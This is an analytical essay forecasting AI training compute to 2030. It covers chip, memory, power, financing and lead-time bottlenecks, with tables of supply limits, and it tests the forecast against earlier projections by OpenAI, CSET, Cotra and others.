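The first TPU shows how strongly a chip can favor one method over another. It ran one convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, at 93% of its peak speed and one LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, at 3%. An engineer choosing between two methods for the same task would have had a strong reason to pick the one that suited the chip, even if the other learned better. If choices like this have shaped the field, estimates of what more compute can achieve apply to the methods that suit current chips, and a better method may look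 worse than it is because nobody has built hardware for it.

But research ideas also shape hardware. Google built the first TPU because its speech-recognition networks needed more computing than it could afford on CPUs. Its main uses for the chip in July 2016 did not include transformers, which researchers introduced in 2017. Later TPUs still trained transformers well because transformers, like the earlier networks, rely on matrix multiplication. A change of model is therefore less likely to make a matrix chip useless. This doesn't refute Hooker, since the transformer may have succeeded partly because it suited existing chips.

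Better software tools could make unusual ideas easier to test. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, had no help from the company's specialists when it wrote the programs Jalapeño needed for an attention method OpenAI had not implemented before. If AI systems can do this routinely, researchers could try a new method on several kinds of chip before judging it. A method that needed something other than large matrix multiplications would still be at a disadvantage, because GPUs and TPUs both devote most of their arithmetic to that operation.

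## Finding which supply limit binds first

GPUs and most custom AI chips come from the same few factories, use the same type of memory and draw on the same electricity supply. Switching between GPUs and custom chips therefore does little to relieve a shortage of any of these. In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of which shortage would first limit training runs if compute kept growing about 4× a year until 2030.

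### The 2024 estimate

Epoch AI considered four possible limits. For each, it estimated how much a single developer could obtain by 2030, then calculated the largest training run that amount would support. It gave every uncertain input a low, a middle and a high value, sampled from the resulting distributions, and linked inputs that tend to move together, such as growth in power and growth in chip production. It assumed that runs last two to nine months.

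| Limit | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one location | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several US regions | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP |
| Data, including images and video | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | Minimum time per training step | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

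Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chip production the second. It did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a run, so the table has no row for money.

The power estimate shows how uncertain these ceilings are. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. If that grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030, of which uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, for one training run. Because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, a small change in either would change it a lot. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would have about twice as much.

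### What a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs

Over nine months, at 40% utilisation and 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the run needs

2×10^29 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 2.37×10^7 seconds) ≈ 21 million H100e

That is about 14 times the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 million H100e in November 2026. It is also more than the worldwide total of about 15 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 can supply 946 megawatts to its computing hardware, or about 630 watts per H100e. The last column of the next table uses this per-H100e figure.

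| Run | H100e | Equivalent in Colossus 2 sites | Power for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months, 16-bit numbers | 21 million | 14 | 13 GW |
| Nine months, 8-bit numbers | 11 million | 7 | 7 GW |
| 90 days, 16-bit numbers | 64 million | 43 | 41 GW |

If energy efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year, chips three years newer would cut the 13 GW to about 5 GW. The 2024 study estimated 6 GW, including cooling, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and a slower improvement of 28% a year.

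### Chips: three components that have to arrive together

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. It joins them to the memory with a process called CoWoS, which places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Output depends on the scarcest component:

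chips produced = the smallest of (logic supply / logic per chip), (HBM supply / HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity / packaging per chip)

Doubling the supply of two components doesn't increase chip output if the supply of the third stays the same. Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025.

| Component | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
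|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | about 12% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% by value |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% |

AI companies have a 12% share of logic dies, so they can get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They already have over 90% of the memory and packaging, which leaves almost nobody to outbid, so they must wait for suppliers to expand. The packaging figure is less certain than the memory figure, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at 80–85% after TSMC's expansion.

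Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, faster than the 60% annual growth it had planned. The bottleneck moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and the earlier H200 has 141, so the same supply of HBM is enough for only about half as many B300s as H200s. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

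As of May 2026, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. These offers are strong evidence that memory was holding back production, since buyers wouldn't finance a supplier's factory if they could get the parts elsewhere.

Logic could become the bottleneck later. If AI chips' demand for advanced wafers doubled each year while total production grew 10% a year, near the middle of Epoch AI's 2024 range, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 72% in 2028, and its demand would exceed the entire supply in 2029. If demand grew only 60% a year, AI's share would still be below 80% in 2030. Nvidia's move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process with its Rubin chips tightens supply further, because fewer factory lines can make them.

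### Whether chip supply is growing fast enough

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Training compute has grown 5× a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would double each year.

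That share started very small, so it has room to grow. Suppose a developer owns 12% of the world's AI computing, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, and gives a third of it to one run. To put 21 million H100e on the run, the developer must own about 63 million, which means the world total must be about 530 million. The world had 15 million at the end of 2025. If we ignore retired chips, the date it reaches 530 million depends on how fast new capacity grows.

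| Annual growth in new capacity | World stock reaches 530 million H100e |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | late 2029 |
| 2× | late 2030 |
| 1.6× | mid-2032 |

At the current rate, a nine-month run could therefore finish in 2030 with little time to spare. A developer willing to use two-thirds of its chips would need half the stock and could start most of a year earlier.

### Power: large sites and slow grids

In November 2026 the data centre with the most power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI puts its hardware capacity at 1,037 megawatts, and says about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The five largest planned sites total about 9,100 megawatts, but they serve several competing developers.

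Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites, Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028 on about 1.6 GW, while New Carlisle is expected to reach 1.7 million on about 1.9 GW. At Hyperion's efficiency, a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 9 GW, or nearly six sites of Hyperion's size.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace the record would be about 3.6 GW by the time Fairwater is complete, well above Fairwater's planned capacity. Either growth in site size is slowing, or developers will soon start on larger sites and build them very quickly. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, one started in 2027 could still be ready for a training run in 2030.

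Expanding the grid takes longer. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that US transmission lines typically take about ten years to build, that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and that transformers could take up to two years to arrive. A developer can avoid some of these delays by generating electricity on site. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and US companies added about 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010.

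The cost of generating electricity is unlikely to stop developers from scaling up training. Epoch AI calculated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s, even with carbon capture. That figure could rise to 40% by 2030 because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient.

Political and local disputes are harder to solve with money. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its site in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, named gas pipelines as another obstacle. These examples date from 2024. Sites completed since then show that some developers can get around such problems, but not that a developer could do so for 9 GW at once.

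### Money: the cost of one run

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's recent deals support that figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found $34.5 billion of debt for slightly more than 1 GW of TPU systems, plus $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity. Adding the cost per gigawatt of the systems and the buildings gives about $45 billion.

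At $50 billion per gigawatt, 9 GW costs $450 billion, and the 5 GW that more efficient chips might need costs $250 billion. Spread over a five-year lease, that is $50 billion to $90 billion a year before interest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A leading developer could therefore afford the lease within a year or two if its revenue kept up.

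Anthropic's case also shows how a company can borrow far more than its income seems to justify. Its annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025. A separate company borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the hardware if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

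Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term. The evidence for this is good for 2026 and 2027, but the financing structure depends on Anthropic's continued growth and moves risk to suppliers whose own sales depend on the same boom. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out computing power and have to raise the money for it.

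### Money: the cost of the whole industry

The total supply of chips depends on spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Since 2023, capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. At those rates, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's had already done so by June, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

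A company can spend more than its cash flow and still make a profit. All five companies are profitable, and they can borrow, sell shares or lease equipment, as FactSet (2026) reports they increasingly do. But they have less cash to spare. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

Growth in spending accounts for much of the growth in chip supply. New capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, so spending growth of about 70% a year would account for the rest (1.49 × 1.7 ≈ 2.5). If spending stopped growing, new capacity would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

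Analysts expect something close to that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If new capacity followed those totals and performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the world stock would reach 530 million H100e in the first half of 2031, more than a year later than on the current trend.

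Forecasts this far ahead are weak evidence, since even the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But growth of 70% a year can't last long, because it would take annual spending to $6.5 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the roughly $60 trillion that workers earn worldwide each year. Investors might fund that if AI were clearly replacing a large share of that labour, but otherwise growth has to slow.

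### How lead times slow growth when nothing runs out

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger projects have longer lead times, measured from planning a project to using the result.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
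| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because returns are uncertain, so investors prefer to expand in steps and see whether each one pays before funding the next. If they committed to every future expansion today, a longer lead time would delay each project without changing the growth rate much, as long as developers ordered early enough.

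Suppose each project expands compute tenfold, and investors need a year of sales to judge it before funding the next. If a project takes one year to build, the cycle takes two years and compute grows 3.2× a year. With a two-year build, growth falls to 2.2× a year, and with a three-year build to 1.8×. These growth rates would apply even if chips, power and money were plentiful.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, though it said the effect could be half as large. It also noted that training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

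Developers have since done better than the essay expected. It put growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2× a year, while Epoch AI's latest estimate is 3×. It expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, while the current estimate is 2028. But not every project has sped up, and an earlier Epoch AI forecast had Fairwater, probably the Wisconsin site, fully operational by September 2027, several months earlier than the current estimate. Lead times probably matter most for chip factories, where a developer can't shorten the work by putting up several buildings at once.

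*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that also predicts slower growth, calculates that the largest training systems grew about 3.55× a year from the one used for GPT-4 in 2022 to OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. At that rate of hardware growth, training compute can grow 5× a year only if runs also get longer, use shorter number formats or achieve higher utilisation. The remaining gains from each of these are limited.

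### Limits that people choose

A developer may also decide not to train on the chips it has. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 over safety concerns. When compute is growing 5× a year, a one-month delay makes the largest run at any given date about 13% smaller, and a one-year delay makes it 80% smaller. The developer can use the chips for other work during a pause and catch up later, unless a regulator or an agreement between companies makes the pause last.

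Customer demand may take more compute away from training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

Environmental commitments are also a choice. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030, which discouraged them from using gas, one of the fastest sources of new power. Epoch AI doubted that the pledges would hold under enough economic pressure.

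### The ranking for 2027

Memory is the most likely limit in 2027, followed by sites with enough power, then money. Memory makers have already sold their output, and a production line ordered now would be ready too late to help much. The data and latency limits are further away. A run of 1.4×10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs only about two passes over the high-quality web text.

Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in nine months. If the run had started in November 2026, it would have finished in August 2027, almost exactly on the 5× trend from Grok 4. The hardware for an on-trend run therefore exists, but the run would occupy the whole site, which Epoch AI lists as serving SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's June list shows no larger site until October 2027. More memory would ease this competition for compute by letting manufacturers make more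 chips.

Power would become the first limit to bind if finished chips began to pile up in warehouses because data centres lacked the power to run them. Falling HBM prices at the same time would strengthen that conclusion.

### The ranking for 2030

By 2030, money is likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chip factories, power, data and latency. This differs from Epoch AI's 2024 ranking, which put power first but did not estimate a spending limit. Developers have since built gigawatt sites in about two years, and a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP may need only 5 to 9 GW across several sites. But spending would have to rise more than eightfold from 2026 to stay on trend.

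The order of the first three limits is uncertain because they affect one another. Investors who expect high returns will also pay for factories and power plants. A shortage of good web text would make such a run less worthwhile before making it impossible, since the developer would have to repeat the text about eight times or find a substitute. The latency wall limits only runs far larger than this one.

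Hyperscaler spending in 2028 should show whether money or chip factories will be the first limit. If it reaches about $2.2 trillion, it will still be on the 70% trend, and chip factories will probably become the first limit. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so one not started by the end of 2026 will add little capacity before 2031. If spending is closer to the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect, money will remain the first limit. Power would become the first limit if build times for gigawatt sites rose to four years or more, because a site begun in 2027 would then not be ready for a training run that has to start by early 2030.

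## Assembling a forecast to 2030 and testing it against past forecasts

A forecast of training compute in 2030 needs a starting point and an annual growth factor. The natural starting point is Grok 4's training run, which used 5×10^26 FLOP as of July 2025 and is the largest with a published estimate. Doubling the annual growth factor multiplies the result by 32 over five years, so the choice of growth factor matters more than the exact starting point.

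### Three growth rates and what they require

The next table extends three rates to mid-2030. The chip counts assume a nine-month run with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The shares assume a world stock of 530 million H100e in late 2029, when such a run would start. The costs are scaled from the earlier estimate of $250–450 billion for a cluster that can complete 2×10^29 FLOP.

| Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2030 | H100e needed | Share of the world's AI chips | Cost of the cluster |
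|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 5×10^28 FLOP | 5 million | 1% | $60–110 billion |
| 4× | 5×10^29 FLOP | 54 million | 10% | $0.6–1.2 trillion |
| 5× | 1.6×10^30 FLOP | 165 million | 31% | $2.0–3.5 trillion |

If the largest training run grows 2.5× a year, it grows only as fast as the world's new AI computing capacity, so it uses a constant share of the chips. The developer still has to spend about 70–90% more each year, because chip performance per dollar improves by only 33–49% a year.

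The 4× rate is close to the long-run average. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, mainly because supercomputers got larger. OpenAI's total computing power also grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI already held about 12% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing 4× a year and the world's grew 2.5×, OpenAI would hold nearly all of it by mid-2030. To sustain the 4× trend, a developer would therefore have to give one run a larger share of its chips. A developer with 20% of the world's chips would have to commit half of them for nine months, or a quarter if it trained in 8 bits. The cluster would cost as much as the largest cloud companies together are expected to invest in six to twelve months.

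The 5× rate continues the trend since 2020. Sustaining it would take almost a third of the world's chips, or about 15% with 8-bit training, and two to three years of those companies' expected investment. This is physically possible, but either chip production or spending would have to grow much faster than it does now.

The growth of individual sites suggests a rate between 2.5× and 4× a year. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Training runs growing at that rate would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in mid-2030, the size that Epoch AI's 2024 study of supply limits found feasible. A range of 5×10^28 to 2×10^29 FLOP is therefore easier to defend than either higher scenario.

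### Which input matters most

Spending is the most uncertain input to the forecast of the run's size. The next table varies one input at a time, using ranges from earlier sections.

| Input | Range | Effect on the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending by the largest cloud companies in 2030 | $1.2–6.5 trillion | about 5× |
| Length of the run | 90 days to nine months | 3× |
| Share of the developer's chips | one third to two thirds | 2× |
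| Number format | 16 or 8 bits | 2× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 33–49% a year for five years | 1.8× |

The effect of spending is approximate because the run would also use chips bought in earlier years. An error in the estimate for Grok 4 would change every scenario in the same proportion. A larger, undisclosed run would raise the starting point.

Better methods add much more uncertainty. Gains of 3× a year would make each operation 243 times as valuable after five years, and gains of 10× a year would make it 100,000 times as valuable. The next table combines this range with the three growth rates to give effective compute in mid-2030 as a multiple of Grok 4's.

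| Growth in training compute | Methods improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 24,000 | 760,000 | 10 million |
| 4× a year | 250,000 | 8 million | 100 million |
| 5× a year | 760,000 | 24 million | 310 million |

Moving down a column multiplies the result by 32, and moving across a row multiplies it by about 400. Slow growth in compute with methods that improve 6-fold a year gives the same total as fast growth with methods that improve 3-fold a year, because both raise effective compute 15-fold a year.

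Ho and colleagues fitted a capability scale to test scores, and using it leads to a similar conclusion in more familiar terms. On that scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Five years of growth in training compute would add 0.77 units at 2.5× a year and 1.35 units at 5×. Better methods would add about 1.5 units, with a range of 0.5 to 2.5. The slowest and fastest compute scenarios therefore differ by about half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the uncertainty about methods spans about two such steps.

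These calculations treat growth in compute and progress in methods as independent. Because some methods help only in large runs, slow growth in compute is less likely to coincide with very fast progress in methods than the table suggests.

### Forecasts that extended a short trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. The researchers counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three. The two methods agreed within 10% for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that begins the series.

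The measurements were good enough, but the period they covered was unusual. Researchers typically used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016. Much of the growth came from moving from a few chips to a cluster, which a developer can do cheaply only once. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's series. The trend implied about 550-fold growth in compute over those months, but GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that the series lists for AlphaGo Zero.

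OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but wrote that past trends were not enough to predict that it would. By its figures, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. If compute grew tenfold a year while chips improved 35% a year per dollar, a $5 million cluster would become a $1 trillion cluster in about six years, costing about as much as the world then spent on computer hardware each year. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would soon be unaffordable.

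In 2022 CSET calculated when the 3.4-month doubling trend would have to stop. If the price of compute stayed constant, the cost of a leading model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would do so only 11 months later. CSET also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. On the trend, a single model finished in December 2025 would need all of them running for three years. At the speed CSET assumed for each chip, that comes to about 1.6×10^30 FLOP, the amount the 5× scenario reaches in 2030. The largest known training run of 2025 used about 1/3,000 of that.

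CSET was therefore right that the trend would break, and it expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly. Its estimate of chip supply was much too high, as it suspected at the time. It had assumed that data centres bought 37% of Nvidia's GPUs because they provided 37% of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. This hardly affected the conclusion, because when demand grows tenfold a year, even a tenfold overestimate of supply would shift the date when demand overtakes supply by only about a year. At today's slower growth, the same overestimate would shift it by 1.4 years if compute grows 5× a year and by 2.5 years if it grows 2.5×.

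CSET's forecast for a single model was more accurate. It defined GPT-4 as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and used OpenAI's scaling law to estimate that training would take at least 3.9×10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the real GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP. The match is partly luck, since that scaling law recommended too many parameters and too little data. CSET was less accurate in advising that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, since developers achieved both.

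### Forecasts that underestimated better methods

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examines how much performance improves with more compute, rather than how fast compute grows. It starts with the theoretical minimum compute needed to reduce error. Prediction error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, training takes at least 16 (4 × 4) times as much compute.

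Thompson and colleagues next collected 1,058 research papers and fitted error against compute. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 15,000. For three other tasks, including machine translation, the power was around 50, so reducing the error by a tenth would take almost 200 times as much. They concluded that progress along the same lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable for economic, technical and environmental reasons.

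Returns do diminish this steeply. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the compute needed to train a language model is inversely proportional to the 5.6th power of its reducible loss. But the conclusion about timing was premature, since the compute used in the largest known training run grew 1,600-fold in the five years after GPT-3. A model that can do many jobs can also earn back a training cost that no improvement on ImageNet would justify.

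The fit across papers also mixed different methods, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend, they found that three years of improvements in methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2× a year. They doubted that this applied fully at the frontier. They were right that further progress would need far more efficient methods, but developers found such methods while also spending much more on compute.

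Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the computation in brains and evolution. Its compute forecast had three main assumptions. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP. The compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result.

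The assumptions about money and hardware have held up well. GPT-4.5 probably cost about $0.4 billion to train, though taking the top of Epoch AI's ranges gives $1.2 billion. The assumed hardware doubling every 2.5 years is growth of 32% a year, almost the same as the 33% that Nvidia's GPUs achieved between 2018 and 2024. The assumption about methods was far too cautious. It implies a three- to sixfold gain over five years, whereas improvement of 3× a year gives a 243-fold gain.

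Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. That was one old result in image recognition, and later studies of language models found faster progress. If Cotra's spending and price assumptions hold after 2025, training compute will grow only 1.9× a year and reach about 10^28 FLOP in 2030, less than in any of the three scenarios above.

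### A forecast built from the chip supply

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It estimated that AI chips would improve 1.35× a year and that production, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would grow 1.65× a year. At these rates, the world total would rise from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

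*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents in data dated 8 January 2026. The forecast was therefore at most 20% too high, which is within the usual error of such counts. Some of the gap may come from older chips, because Epoch AI leaves out Google's chips from before 2023 and those of several other designers from before 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 5 million. The two figures for production in 2025 nearly agree, at 11 million in the forecast and about 10 million in Epoch AI's data.

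Dean's forecast for 2026 also looks good, though the evidence so far is a trend rather than a full count. If production grew 2.5× from 10 million, it would reach 25 million H100e in 2026 and bring the year-end total to 40 million, matching both of his figures. He also expected the leading company to spend $30–40 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

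The forecast of training runs has less support. Dean projected a run of 10^27 FLOP finishing in May 2025, one of 4×10^27 in February 2026 and one of 2×10^28 in March 2027. The largest known run is half the size of the first of these. Developers may not have disclosed larger runs, but Dean's assumptions about how they use their chips were also doubtful. Dean assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs and only 4% to research experiments, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of it went to experiments, though the two may define these categories differently. A forecast of the largest run can be wrong even when the forecast of chip supply is right, because the size of the run also depends on how developers divide their compute.

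### The same errors in current forecasts

The forecast still depends on which years the trend is fitted to. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, and a later fit to quarterly sales since 2024 gave 2.5×. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, uses 2.3×. These rates measure slightly different things, but compounded over five years they give growth of between 64× and 390×. A forecaster who fitted only the surge of 2023 would have made the same mistake as those who extended the 3.4-month doubling.

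Forecasters have also tended to treat the current bottleneck as permanent. In 2022 CSET called data traffic between chips arguably the main impediment to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that transformers could be split across many more chips. Two years later Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs. Packaging, memory and power have each since been the main bottleneck. Engineers and suppliers concentrate on whatever is scarcest, so a shortage usually delays growth only until they relieve it. A lack of money is different because it also slows work on every other shortage.

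### Whether growth slows after 2028

Epoch AI argues that the best forecast is for present trends to continue unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. It expects training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year and to reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It finds that none of the constraints it considers (data, power, chips and latency) clearly prevents this. It also expects inference to grow alongside training without displacing it, because a better-trained model needs less inference for the same quality of answer. It thinks the most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy.

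The report's figures are not quite consistent. It describes the runs of 2030 as 1,000 times larger than today's largest, so if those runs use 10^29 FLOP, today's largest uses 10^26. Starting from Grok 4, a thousandfold increase gives 5×10^29 FLOP, and reaching 10^29 takes growth of only 2.9× a year. The report also says that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, which leaves room for runs to grow faster than capacity for a limited time. If capacity grows 2.3× a year and runs stay the same length, frontier runs that grow 5× a year would need all of it in less than five years, and runs that grow 4× a year would need all of it in less than seven.

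*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much of the recent growth in hardware, 3.55× a year, comes from higher spending. The cost of a frontier training system has been rising about 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion for 100,000 H100s to $22–28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It calls the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4× a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth forecast for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

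The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the extra compute will improve models enough to attract the money. Sparse mixture-of-experts models may need several times more data per active parameter than dense ones. The essay estimates that a run of 5×10^28 FLOP could need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion. It also cites an experiment in which models trained by RL solved more problems than their base models when both had a few attempts, but fewer when both had many. The base models caught up at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that RL had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The experiment is weak evidence about 2028, because the training runs were short and developers have since used much more RL.

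Readers of the essay disputed the size of the slowdown. One estimated that compute would still grow about 1.56× a year, with 1.3× from chip production and 1.2× from better hardware. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink when demand weakened, which would make chips cheaper. The essay's author replied that this could happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by at most 2.8. A slowdown in compute would also take time to show in AI systems, since developers need a few years to make full use of the chips they already have.

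The two forecasts hardly differ for 2030. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP in 2028, followed by two years of growth at 1.4× a year, gives 10^29 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's headline figure. They diverge after 2030, since in the five years to 2035 compute would grow about fivefold at 1.4× a year and about a thousandfold at 4×.

Epoch AI's forecast and the slowdown argument differ on whether AI revenue will grow fast enough to pay for systems more expensive than the $140 billion one. In both, chip performance per dollar improves about 1.4× a year, and further growth requires more money. Epoch AI points out that the revenue of leading AI companies has been growing 2–3× a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 on that trend. The slowdown argument depends on the assumption that revenue of that size would require abilities that larger training runs may not deliver.

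Spending so far favours Epoch AI's side. Leasing a $140 billion system over five years costs $28 billion a year before interest. Anthropic was already spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $770 billion system would be harder to fund, at about $154 billion a year on the same terms. A developer that gave it a third of its compute budget would need a total compute budget of about $460 billion a year. A company that spends as much as Anthropic does now would have to double its spending every year to reach that level by early 2030.
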